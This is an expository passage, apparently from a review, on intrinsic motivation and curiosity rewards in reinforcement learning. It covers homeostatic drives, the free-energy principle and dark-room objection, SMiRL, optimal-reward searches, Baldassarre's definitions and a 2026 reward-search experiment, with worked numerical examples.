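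The guarantee covers only undiscounted totals, although discounting helped with the alarm. Suppose one action reveals a bit now and nothing later, while another reveals that bit and a second one together, ten steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth 2 × 0.35, or 0.70, so the agent chooses the first and learns one bit instead of two.

The agent's choices also depend on how its designer measures changes in belief. In another example, the agent can learn either four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities is 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, because every intermediate change adds to the total. An agent with this reward would therefore choose the second option, even though it would learn one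 bit fewer.

Sometimes no reward can lead to complete exploration. If a machine lets the agent read either of two unknown bits but never both, every policy misses at least one bit. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that is always higher for a policy that strictly dominates another, but prove that no algorithm can calculate it for every policy.

### A motive to seek information

An agent that watches the colours forever is intrinsically motivated under the information-content definition, although it already understands the display. A definition based on gaining knowledge and skills would exclude both this agent and the robot that stares at a blank wall.

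An information reward therefore motivates an agent but doesn't guarantee that it will learn. Whether it learns depends on the formula, the discount factor and what is possible in the agent's world. The learning algorithm matters too, but Viteri and colleagues consider only agents that have already found the best policy for their reward. A real program might try inspection many times before settling on play, and its training data would then contain the answers even though it never inspects under its final policy.

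## Is seeking information itself a homeostatic drive?

People often talk about curiosity as if it were a kind of hunger, in which an open question creates a need and the answer satisfies it. Several psychologists built theories on this comparison, and some designers of curious agents call part of the agents' reward "homeostatic". If curiosity works like hunger, it is harder to justify calling curiosity intrinsic and hunger extrinsic.

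### Two meanings of "homeostatic"

In the narrow sense, a homeostatic motive maintains something the body needs, such as blood sugar or battery charge. In the wider sense, it returns any variable to a set point. Cruise control is homeostatic only in the wider sense, since a car doesn't need to travel at any particular speed.

Exploring corrects no tissue deficit, as White objected, so curiosity is not a homeostatic drive in the narrow sense. It could still be one in the wider sense, because an agent could hold its uncertainty or its prediction error near some target.

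If seeking information is a homeostatic drive, the simplest target is zero dissonance or uncertainty. In 1957 Leon Festinger proposed that people try to reduce cognitive dissonance, a mismatch between what they think and what they perceive. In 1972 Jerome Kagan proposed that reducing uncertainty is a primary human motive. According to Oudeyer and Kaplan, critics replied that people also do many things that increase their uncertainty.

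Suppose an agent's drive is its uncertainty in bits, and it gains reward when the drive falls and loses reward when it rises. It finds a closed box that is equally likely to contain any of eight things. Its uncertainty rises by 3 bits, so it loses 3. Opening the box at the next step earns 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is −3 + 2.7 = −0.3, so the agent would have done better never to find the box. The same reward rule usefully stops a robot from draining its battery in order to recharge it, but it gives a curious agent a reason to avoid new questions. If the agent were rewarded when its uncertainty fell but not penalized when it rose, it would look for closed boxes.

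### A preference for medium novelty

Other psychologists put the set point above zero. J. McVicker Hunt thought that children and adults look for an optimal amount of incongruity, and Dember and Earl similarly proposed that people look for an optimal gap between what they expect and what a stimulus is like. Berlyne observed that the most rewarding situations were between the familiar and the completely new. According to *On what motivates us*, a 2022 review, Hebb and McClelland held that people maintain an optimal state of mind just as they maintain an optimal state of the body.

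Oudeyer and Kaplan turn this idea into a reward that peaks at a chosen prediction error, E*:

r = C₁·e^(−C₂(E − E*)²)

C₁ sets the size of the reward and C₂ how quickly it falls on either side of the peak. If both are 1 and the chosen error is 2, the rewards are as follows.

| Prediction error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The natural logarithm of this reward is −(E − 2)², the negative of a squared-deviation drive that regulates prediction error instead of battery charge. Unlike a drive based on uncertainty alone, this one can make an agent explore. A robot whose error in a busy workshop has fallen from 2 to 1 gets more reward by moving to a place it predicts less well, and it has to keep moving as it learns.

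One weakness of the formula shows at screen B, the fair coin, where the squared error is 0.25 at every look. If the designer chose 0.25 as the set point, the coin would earn the highest possible reward forever. Another problem, raised by Oudeyer and Kaplan, is that an engineer has to choose the set point by intuition. A single threshold for all of a robot's senses may also work badly, because the same error can be trivial in one situation and large in another.

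They present learning progress as a way to model Berlyne's observation without a threshold, since it also leads an agent to activities of medium difficulty. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could easily conclude that it had a set point for novelty. The observation is therefore weak evidence that curiosity is homeostatic, even in the wider sense.

A reward can still be intrinsic if the designer gives it a set point. Swapping the names of two sensors doesn't change the total prediction error, so it doesn't change the error's distance from the set point. Hunger fails this relabelling test because of what its variable stands for, not because it has a set point.

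### Boredom and familiarity

Oudeyer and Kaplan also divide intrinsic motivations into homeostatic and heterostatic. A homeostatic motivation can be satisfied and returns the agent to equilibrium after a disturbance, while a heterostatic one pushes the agent out of equilibrium and away from its habits. Rewarding small prediction errors, which keeps a robot at a blank wall, is close to homeostatic, and they connect it with "cognitive homeostasis", whereas rewarding large errors is heterostatic.

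Two papers from Araya, a company in Tokyo, combine the two kinds. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, explain their method with a game of catch. The thrower knows where it is aiming, but the catcher has to learn where the ball usually goes. Each time the catcher's predictions improve, the thrower earns a reward. Once the catcher expects a throw, that throw is boring and earns nothing, so the thrower tries another.

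In the program, the thrower is a policy with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The catcher is a second model that predicts the next state without being given the action. The agent's reward is how much the divergence between the two predictions falls when the catcher learns. Suppose the ball goes left and the catcher had assigned left and right equal probability, so the divergence is 1 bit. If learning raises its probability for left to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.32 bits and the reward is 0.68. If another throw to the left raises the probability to 0.95, the reward is only 0.25.

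Yu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where forces pulled the agent towards one place and pushed it away from others. The agent had no task and gathered experience for 30,000 steps. Its model then trained on that experience for another 30,000 steps. The table shows the model's average error over 128 runs, as a percentage of the largest distance between states in the test data.

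| Source of experience | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Examples spread evenly over all situations | 0.84 |
| Agent with the boredom reward | 1.24 |
| Agent with a learning-progress reward | 1.29 |
| Agent given random samples of the boredom agents' rewards | 1.30 |
| Agent given random rewards of a fixed average size | 1.63 |
| Random actions | 22.15 |

The boredom reward did better than learning progress by a small margin that is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent in the fourth row did almost as well, and regardless of its own actions, it received rewards that other agents had earned at the same point in their training. So most of the advantage over random actions can't come from being bored with the right things. The simulation also contained no randomness, so it didn't test how the method would cope with a noisy television.

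Yu and colleagues use "homeostatic" here to describe the catcher's learning, which reduces the divergence towards zero. The policy receives a reward only for progress in lowering the divergence, not for a low divergence itself. Every program that learns to predict reduces its errors in this way, so "homeostatic" describes how the agent learns rather than its motive, which is purely heterostatic.

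In the other paper, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, start from the narrow sense. An animal has to keep itself supplied with food, water and heat, they argue, and so has to balance curiosity against familiar ways of acting. Their reward is

r = e_f − α·e_k

where e_f is the error of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The error e_k belongs to a model that also knows what the agent will do after that. Knowing this helps because the agent's next action depends on where it is. If a robot is about to turn sharply, for instance, it is probably at a doorway. The designer chooses α, the weight of the familiarity term.

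With α = 1, an agent earns 2 in a place where the errors are 3 and 1, and nothing from static that leaves both errors at 3. With α = 7, it earns −4 in the same place and −18 from the static, so it does better somewhere completely predictable, where it earns 0.

Magrans de Abril and Kanai tested values of α from 0 to 7 in a world of three rooms. When each episode began in a random place, agents with larger values learned more accurate models, and those with α = 7 gathered around the doors, where movement was hardest to predict. The lowest mean squared error among these agents was 0.87, but an agent acting at random reached 0.67. They consider this comparison unfair because the random starting places exposed the random agent to the whole world. When every episode began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room only 145 times in 150,000 episodes, far less often than an agent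 with any value of α.

The argument starts from homeostasis in the narrow sense, but the formula rewards familiarity. It has no term for food, water or heat, and an agent that followed it would let its battery run flat.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that all living things do is keep their surprise low. A fish can survive in water and almost nowhere else, so water is unsurprising for a fish and land is very surprising. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) describes how the need to stay within the body's limits then becomes "a proximal avoidance of surprise".

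An organism usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce its free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than its surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in bits is

F = D(q(x)‖p(x|o)) − log₂ p(o)

Here o is what the organism observes and x is the hidden cause. The distribution q(x) is what it currently believes about the cause, and p(x|o) is what it ought to believe, given its model of the world. The last term is surprise.

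Lundh's (2026) review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, repeats the book's example of an apple that turns out on closer inspection to be a frog. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that a green thing on the grass is an apple and otherwise thinks it is a frog. Then it jumps. An apple would do that 1 per cent of the time, perhaps in a gust of wind, and a frog half the time. The jump therefore had a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, which gives a surprise of 4.1 bits. The observer should now be 85 per cent sure that it is a frog. Until they update their belief, the divergence between the old belief and the updated one adds 2 bits to the surprise, so the free energy is 6.1 bits. After the update, it falls to 4.1 bits.

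Perception can't reduce free energy any further, but action can, by changing what the organism observes next. In another of Lundh's examples, someone who feels too hot opens a window. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to reduce free energy.

### Why not sit in the dark?

An obvious objection is that the least surprising place is a dark, silent room, and animals don't look for one and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

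Thornton poses a dilemma for the theory that agents act to reduce surprise. If agents calculate surprise from how often they have received each sensation, they should go to the nearest dark room. If they can calculate it from any interpretation of the world, almost any behaviour reduces surprise on some interpretation, which makes the theory true by definition.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Consider an animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among eight sights in a busy street. A dark room has an entropy of 0 bits, because it always looks the same, but each look at it surprises the animal by 6.6 bits. The street has an entropy of 3 bits and an average surprise of 3.01 bits. The animal would therefore leave for the street if it minimised surprise, although minimising entropy would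 keep it in the room. Friston adds that some animals live in caves and have evolved to expect them.

Thornton objected that the principle of minimising surprise doesn't specify how a robot should assign probabilities. Thornton imagined four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise. They see a patch of pink, which is an elephant on the pitch. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of the patch's edge. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third finds pink too smooth and wanders off until it comes across a tartan flag. The fourth recognises an elephant and flees. They behave differently only because they assign probabilities differently.

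Friston answered that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. Clark objected that this assumes a particular way of life by which to compare the robots, whereas many species share a wood and none is the best. Friston accepted that minimum surprise alone is a tautology, like saying that the fittest survive, but maintained that free energy explains how organisms keep surprise low. The three did not reach agreement.

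People still raise the dark-room objection. Lundh quotes a recent book in which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that the dark room would smooth things out best and that "there's more to life than that". Lundh also gives Friston's reply that surprise exists only in relation to a model, and that human models don't favour dark rooms.

This reply answers the dark-room objection but doesn't explain curiosity. The animal leaves the room because, under its model, it should be in the street. If we swapped the labels for darkness and one of the street sights without changing the model, the animal would have a much weaker reason to leave. It avoids the dark much as it would avoid hunger. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats why agents don't choose the dark room and why they actively explore as separate questions.

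### Turning on the light

To explain exploration, Friston and others added a rule for planning. An agent compares the free energy that it expects from each possible course of action. Biehl and colleagues write the value of an action, the negative of its expected free energy, as

V = −H(O|X) − D(p(O)‖p*(O))

O is what the agent would observe, and X is the hidden state of the world. The distribution p* describes the observations the agent is meant to have, and somebody has to supply it. The first term penalises observations that would be ambiguous even to an agent that knew the hidden state. The second penalises any difference between the expected and desired observations.

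The divergence includes the entropy of the observations, H(O). Taking that entropy out and combining it with the first term gives mutual information, so the same value is

V = I(O;X) + Σ p(o) log₂ p*(o)

The first term is now epistemic and measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. The other term is higher when the agent expects observations with a high desired probability.

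Suppose an agent is in a dark room with food on either the left or the right, both equally likely. If it switches on the light, it sees where the food is and gains 1 bit of information; otherwise, it sees only darkness. The table gives the value of each choice for three sets of preferences.

| Desired probability of darkness, food on the left, food on the right | Leave the light off | Switch it on |
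|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 − 1.58 = −1.58 | 1 − 1.58 = −0.58 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 − 0.32 = −0.32 | 1 − 3.32 = −2.32 |
| 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0 − 5.64 = −5.64 | 1 − 1.03 = −0.03 |

The agent in the first row has no preferences and switches the light on purely for information. The agent in the second row prefers darkness, as a cave animal would, and this preference outweighs the bit of information it would gain. The agent in the last row switches the light on both for information and because it prefers light.

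The two motives also change differently over time. Once the agent knows where the food is, switching the light on again brings no information. The agent without preferences is then indifferent to the light, but the agent that prefers light is not. Renaming the three observations doesn't change the bit of information, but it can change the preference term. So the relabelling test separates the two parts of V as clearly as it separates a novelty bonus from a reward for cans.

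Biehl and colleagues set the preference term aside for most of their paper because it "is used to encode extrinsic value". They also include a term from Friston's later work, the information the agent expects to gain about how the world works. They point out that this term is identical to the reward of what other researchers call knowledge-seeking agents.

Writers on active inference sometimes suggest that expected free energy follows from the free-energy principle, which would make this form of curiosity a consequence of staying alive. Biehl and colleagues tested this by separating how an agent updates its beliefs, how it approximates beliefs that are too hard to calculate, how it scores possible actions and how it picks one. They found that empowerment, predictive information or information gain could replace expected free energy as the score without changing the other parts, because an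 agent that can predict the results of its actions has what it needs to calculate any of them. A designer can add the preference term to any of these scores.

Researchers can therefore compare several kinds of curiosity in agents that are otherwise identical, so any difference in behaviour must come from the motive. Those who study other intrinsic rewards can also use a method of inference and action that neuroscientists consider biologically plausible. The result shows that an agent can minimise free energy when it forms beliefs about the world and be curious in some other way, or not be curious at all. It is a mathematical result and doesn't predict which motive would work best.

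### Keeping order in an unstable world

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents a reward for low surprise with no preferences supplied from outside. A program estimates how probable each state is from the states that the agent has visited so far in the episode. The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r = log p(s)

The agent receives more reward in a familiar state than in an unfamiliar one. It also observes the program's current estimates, so the reward is a fixed function of its observations.

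Such an agent has little reason to act in a quiet world, but Berseth and colleagues argue that the real world is rarely quiet. A robot that stays outdoors faces sun, rain and snow whatever it does. Building a shelter is unfamiliar and lowers its reward at first, but the view from inside hardly changes, which raises its reward in the long run. On this account, an agent can't simply sit in a dark room, because it would first have to build one and then keep the weather out.

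To check how far this applies to several games, researchers compared the entropy of the states that two agents visited with that of an agent acting at random. One agent sought novelty using random network distillation, and the other used SMiRL.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | SMiRL agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, holding a line against enemies | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
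| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable game. In Tetris, blocks keep arriving and pile up in new patterns even if the player does nothing, so seeking novelty adds little, while keeping order takes skill. In Berzerk, keeping order is easy and the player has to work to find anything new. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do well in games like Tetris and badly in most Atari games.

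In Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly without receiving the score. It stopped losing games and did as well as an agent trained directly to avoid losing. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL started out sliding towards a cliff and learned to brace itself against the ground, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off because there are many different ways to fall.

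These results are the reverse of those from games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where novelty led to points, but they depend on the choice of games in the same way. A Tetris player loses when the screen fills with an unusual jumble of blocks, so an agent that avoids unusual states also avoids losing.

An agent can also be rewarded for both low surprise and novelty. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the only safe room was behind randomly placed doors. Searching for the doors increased surprise at first but greatly reduced it later. An agent trained with SMiRL alone explored too little to learn this, but one that also received a count bonus learned to search for the doors. The two rewards don't cancel out because the bonus measures novelty relative to everything the agent has ever seen, while SMiRL measures surprise within a single episode.

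Designers can also add a SMiRL term to a task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) does so in a simulation of energy use, where a weight of about 0.12 on that term worked best. Energy use became steadier than with the task reward alone.

### Where the probabilities come from

On Friston's view, needs and curiosity would differ only superficially, because an animal that needs warmth is simply one that expects to be warm. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston call this expectation an optimism bias. The physicist in Friston's conversation with Thornton and Clark therefore sees "no need to recourse to any other principles". Lundh finds it hard to believe that bacteria have beliefs about what is likely to happen. Lundh also notes that Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's book contrasts describing the world with prescribing what should happen, and reads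 this as an admission that values are not just beliefs.

The formula for surprise can express either a need or an interest in order, depending on whether its probabilities are fixed or learned. Yoshida and Man's drive uses this formula, but the designer fixed the probabilities, so a low battery always counts as bad. A SMiRL robot learns its probabilities, so if it had spent the whole episode with a low battery, low charge would be familiar and would not count as bad. Berseth and colleagues describe their agents as reaching "homeostasis", but in the wider sense, where the set point is whatever the agent has got used to.

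Expected free energy has one term for what the agent believes and another for what it is meant to observe. Like a weighted sum of curiosity and task rewards, it puts both motives in a single objective but keeps them separate.

Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can merge when a single set of probabilities contains both. Berseth and colleagues started SMiRL's memory with pictures of Tetris boards that a user wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its blocks to match. Suppose a program estimates each board's probability by counting how often it appears in memory, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A user puts 100 checkerboards into the memory, and the agent then spends 100 moves looking at an empty board. Both boards now have a probability of ½ and earn −1 bit, although the user wanted the checkerboard and the agent had only seen the empty board often. The logarithm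 of a mixture is not a sum of two logarithms, so we can't divide the reward into an intrinsic term and an extrinsic one.

The model in Friston's reply to the dark-room objection is a mixture of this sort, because it includes both expectations that an animal learns and ones that it inherits, some of which are built into its eyes. To tell a wish from a habit in such a model, we have to change its history. If the user's pictures had never been in the memory, the Tetris agent would get no special reward for the checkerboard, but the empty board would be as familiar as before.

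## Is curiosity still intrinsic if it was chosen to serve another end?

Designers usually give a robot a bonus for information because they expect it to do better at some other task. Evolution presumably kept curiosity because curious animals found more food and escaped more predators. Task performance and survival are both separable from exploring, so by Ryan and Deci's definition curiosity would seem to be extrinsic.

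Singh and colleagues point out that nobody in the dispute over Hull's theory doubted that exploring helps animals survive. Psychologists disagreed about whether an animal explores because exploring led to food earlier in its own life. Since the evidence was against this, Singh and colleagues treat curiosity as a primary reward, built in from birth like the taste of food. Curiosity can also make other things rewarding by association. For example, a rat that enjoys exploring might come to like the click of the door that lets it into a new maze.

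The same difference exists in robots. Suppose two robots are rewarded for collecting cans. One also gets a bonus for gaining information, while the other has no such bonus but has learned that unfamiliar corridors often contain cans. If the owner sets the reward for cans to zero, the robot without the bonus gradually loses its reason to explore, while the robot with the bonus keeps exploring until it has learned the building's layout. The designer may have added the bonus only to get more cans, but the robot earns it whether or not it finds any.

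### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a framework for studying how evolution might choose rewards, and Singh and colleagues developed it further in 2010. A fitness function F gives a score to an agent's whole lifetime, such as the number of meals it ate. The researcher fixes the agent's learning algorithm, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments. For each candidate r, the agent lives many lifetimes in environments drawn at random and learns from r alone. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

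r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, E is the average over lifetimes, and argmax means "the r that makes this largest". The agent searches for behaviour that earns reward and never receives its fitness score. The researcher, like evolution, looks for a reward that leads to fitness.

The fitness-based reward, for example 1 point for each meal, is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse than it, and can do better if the agent has limitations. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to care only about how many descendants it has. Real agents lack that understanding, and may die before they learn which of their actions matter. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis also separate the designer's goals from the agent's internal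 rewards, and argue that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent perform better.

### Playing with empty boxes

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated 6 × 6 grid with four rooms and boxes in two of its corners. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half open for one step, and any food inside escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

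Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate rewards, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box positions. They averaged the results over 200 sampled environments, which differed in where the boxes were. In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent did in that time could raise its fitness directly.

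| State of the agent and boxes | Best reward found | Best reward based on food alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, a box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so opening a box improved its reward by 0.04. In another version, where food was available throughout, the best reward gave the agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box.

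Agents with the best reward ate more over their lifetimes than agents rewarded for food alone. They had spent the first half of life opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. They also ran back and forth between the two boxes, which was usually quicker than waiting an average of ten steps for one to close. Agents rewarded for food alone mostly stayed beside one box. Some other rewards led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take enough time to eat.

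A reward for opening boxes also gives the agent more feedback while it is learning. An agent at a closed box has six possible actions. If it chooses at random, it opens the box one time in six, but it opens the box and then eats only one time in 36.

The negative numbers in the table also lead the agent to explore. Its estimates for all actions start near zero, and trying an action while hungry lowers that action's estimate. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries them. This happens even when the reward is based on food alone, so an agent can explore without a reward for information or play.

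The reward for opening boxes is not intrinsic on the information-content definition, although Singh and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic reward for play and manipulation, and it resembles whatever kept Harlow's monkeys working at their latches. The rule rewards the agent because the box is half open, and the thousandth opening earns as much as the first. The reward also fails the relabelling test, because if we swapped the labels for "closed" and "half open", the agent would earn the extra 0.04 for leaving a box shut.

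### A reward for trying something else

In another experiment, the same kind of search favoured a reward for novelty. The agent was a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only when it got there. When the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor.

The bird planned its moves with a model that used only what it could currently observe, so the model couldn't represent where the bird had already looked. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two terms:

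r = β₁·(1 if it has just eaten) + β₂·(1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If it did so two steps ago, the second term is 0.5β₂, and if ten steps ago, 0.9β₂. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
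| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had found food before. A bird given the best reward had the same faulty model, but the novelty term kept it moving to corridors it had not visited recently.

A potential-based bonus would not have solved this problem, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Under the bird's faulty model, the policy that looked best for eating was the one that left the bird stuck. Singh and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards often have to change an agent's behaviour permanently to make up for its limitations.

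The novelty term passes the relabelling test, since c stays the same whatever we call the places and actions. Searches for the reward that led to the most food therefore produced one reward that depends on meaning and another that mostly doesn't. But Singh and colleagues had supplied the components of the reward in both cases. The search for the bird's reward could only adjust the weight on novelty, so it shows that novelty was useful there, but not that evolution would have produced it.

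### A matter of degree?

Singh and colleagues conclude that no feature strictly separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewards differ in how directly the behaviour they encourage leads to evolutionary success. Sex leads to it more directly than childhood play, but both only make it more likely. They add that every primary reward could technically count as intrinsic, because none is evolutionary success itself. Barto also calls a formal distinction between the two kinds of motivation "elusive".

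How directly a reward leads to success depends partly on the environment. In the worm experiment, going to a neglected corridor could bring food within a few steps. In the box experiment, a bird with the same novelty term would have found no food for the first 10,000 steps, however it moved. The term would therefore be close to extrinsic in the worm experiment and far from it in the box experiment.

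Directness also doesn't distinguish curiosity from other motives. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn may not benefit until winter, while a bird that looks into an unfamiliar bush may find a berry at once. On the continuum, burying nuts would be more intrinsic than looking into the bush.

The experiments support the weaker conclusion that evolution could have produced both kinds of motive for the same reason. Eyes and ears also both evolved because they helped animals survive, but seeing and hearing don't differ only in degree.

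### Baldassarre's four differences

Baldassarre (2011), in *What are intrinsic motivations?*, also starts from evolution but distinguishes two kinds of motivation. Extrinsic motivations guide an animal to learn behaviour that increases its fitness directly, while intrinsic motivations lead it to acquire knowledge and skills that increase its fitness only later. Curiosity can therefore serve another end and still be intrinsic, because the definition includes that end. In 2019 Baldassarre set out four differences between the two kinds.

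| | Extrinsic motivation | Intrinsic motivation (core class) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Gaining material resources, or achieving a user's goals | Gaining knowledge and skills |
| What the mechanism measures | Resources in the body or surroundings, or success at the user's goals | The knowledge held in another part of the brain or controller, or a change in it |
| When it helps | As soon as the agent gets the resource or achieves the goal | Later, when the agent uses what it has learned |
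| Recurrence | Returns when the resource runs low | Ends once the agent has learned, unless it forgets |

A motive in the core class needs one component that learns, another that measures how much the first knows or has just learned, and a third that uses the measurement. In a robot, for example, one network might learn to predict camera images, and the size of its errors might direct the arm towards unfamiliar objects. A single component can play two of these roles. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that stores memories, also detects when something is new and triggers the release of dopamine, which helps it store the new memory.

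Count bonuses fall outside the core class because they measure how often the agent has been in a state, not how well any part of the agent has learned about that state. So does empowerment, because it measures what the agent's actions can do. In 2011, Baldassarre treated the core class as the whole of intrinsic motivation, but the 2019 paper also counts these other motives as intrinsic because they help agents gain knowledge and skills.

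This makes membership in the core class depend on how a program works internally. Random network distillation seems to belong to the class because it measures the error of a network that learns, but a count bonus does not, even though both can send an agent to the same unfamiliar rooms. Baldassarre concedes that a count stores something about what the agent has seen.

Baldassarre replies to Singh and colleagues that motives in the core class differ clearly from extrinsic ones, because measuring knowledge is different from measuring food. Baldassarre accepts that there may be a continuum for evolved rewards that encourage useful behaviour without measuring either knowledge or resources, such as the reward for opening boxes. This division seems reasonable.

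The four differences don't always go together. The bird's reward for visiting neglected corridors serves to gather information, but it comes back whenever the bird has been away for a while, much as hunger does, because the formula measures time since the last visit. That makes sense in a world where worms keep moving, since what the bird learned on its last visit soon goes out of date.

Delayed benefits also make intrinsic motives hard to evaluate. Baldassarre suggests dividing an agent's life into a phase of free learning and a phase of tasks, as Singh and colleagues did with their empty boxes. The REAL robot competition works this way. A simulated arm plays with objects without a goal or reward, and the organisers then test whether it can put them into particular arrangements.

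In *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, Andringa, van den Bosch and Vlaskamp (2013) object that the 2011 definitions leave out how an agent appraises its surroundings. Those definitions tie extrinsic motivation to the body's needs and intrinsic motivation to the state of the brain. If they are applied strictly, the researchers argue, a well-fed agent standing on a railway track might watch an approaching train with fascination and would move only if it became thirsty before the train arrived. In their own account, agents explore freely only when their surroundings seem safe.

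The criticism is partly fair. Baldassarre (2019) allows extrinsic motives to respond to things outside the body, but gives the smell of prey and the presence of a mate as examples, not dangers. An agent can learn to act before a need arises, as the rats with the alcohol cue did, but it can't learn to avoid trains by being hit by one. It would need an inborn fear of large approaching objects. Baldassarre could call that fear extrinsic because it protects the body, although the fear doesn't measure a material resource.

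### Searching for a set of needs

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards shaped like homeostatic drives. The agents were neural networks learning to solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each agent had four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, and changing a door or opening a box. The drive was

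V = Σ w·h²

where h is the level of a need, which starts at 0.5, and w is its weight. When an event relieved a need, the agent's reward was the fall in V. The search set the weight of each need, how much the event relieved it and how fast it grew back, which makes 12 numbers in all. Agents also received a reward for solving the puzzle.

Metoyer scored each candidate by the agent's average success rate over the whole of training on two puzzles, so that learning faster raised the score. One search focused on candidates similar to those that had already done well, and another picked candidates at random. Each search tried 120 candidates and gave each one three training runs per puzzle. The best three from each search then got ten more runs per puzzle, which brought the total to 1,560 runs.

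Metoyer needed those extra runs because three runs per puzzle were not enough to rank the candidates reliably. On retesting, the score of the guided search's eventual winner fell from 0.69 to 0.60, while that of the random search's winner rose from 0.61 to 0.63.

Metoyer then compared the two winners with other rewards, using 20 new runs for each puzzle. One puzzle, which had not been used in the search, required the agent to get a key from a side room, unlock a door and reach the object behind it. The comparison included a hand-wired reward that Metoyer had designed for earlier experiments (Metoyer, 2026, *Satisfied, Not Solving*). In the unseen puzzle, it rewarded only picking up keys, opening the locked door and seeing new views. The table gives the average success rate over training and, in brackets, the number of runs that reliably solved the puzzle.

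| Reward added to the task reward | Unseen puzzle | Training puzzle 1 | Training puzzle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Count bonus for new views | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Winner of the guided search | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-wired reward | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

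The best reward from the guided search clearly helped on the unseen puzzle, but the agent solved it in 4 of 20 runs with that reward and in all 20 with the hand-wired one. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the searched reward was at a disadvantage because the puzzle had several doors. The agent earned a reward for opening its first door, which was not necessarily the locked one, but not for opening later doors. In the second training puzzle, the hand-wired reward responded to any pickup or door and did much worse than the searched one.

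### Which side of the line?

The guided search's winner can be divided into four rewards, since V is a sum with one term for each need. At the start of an episode, relieving a need earns a quarter of its weight, or about 0.14 for a new view, 0.16 for a pickup, 0.24 for putting something down and 0.10 for a door or box. Only the need for new views grows back, so relieving each of the others earns reward once per episode.

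The reward term for new views depends on comparing what the agent sees with what it has seen before. Renaming the contents of the views would not change it, so it is intrinsic under the information-content definition. Its drive-like form doesn't change this, because the agent's body doesn't need new views.

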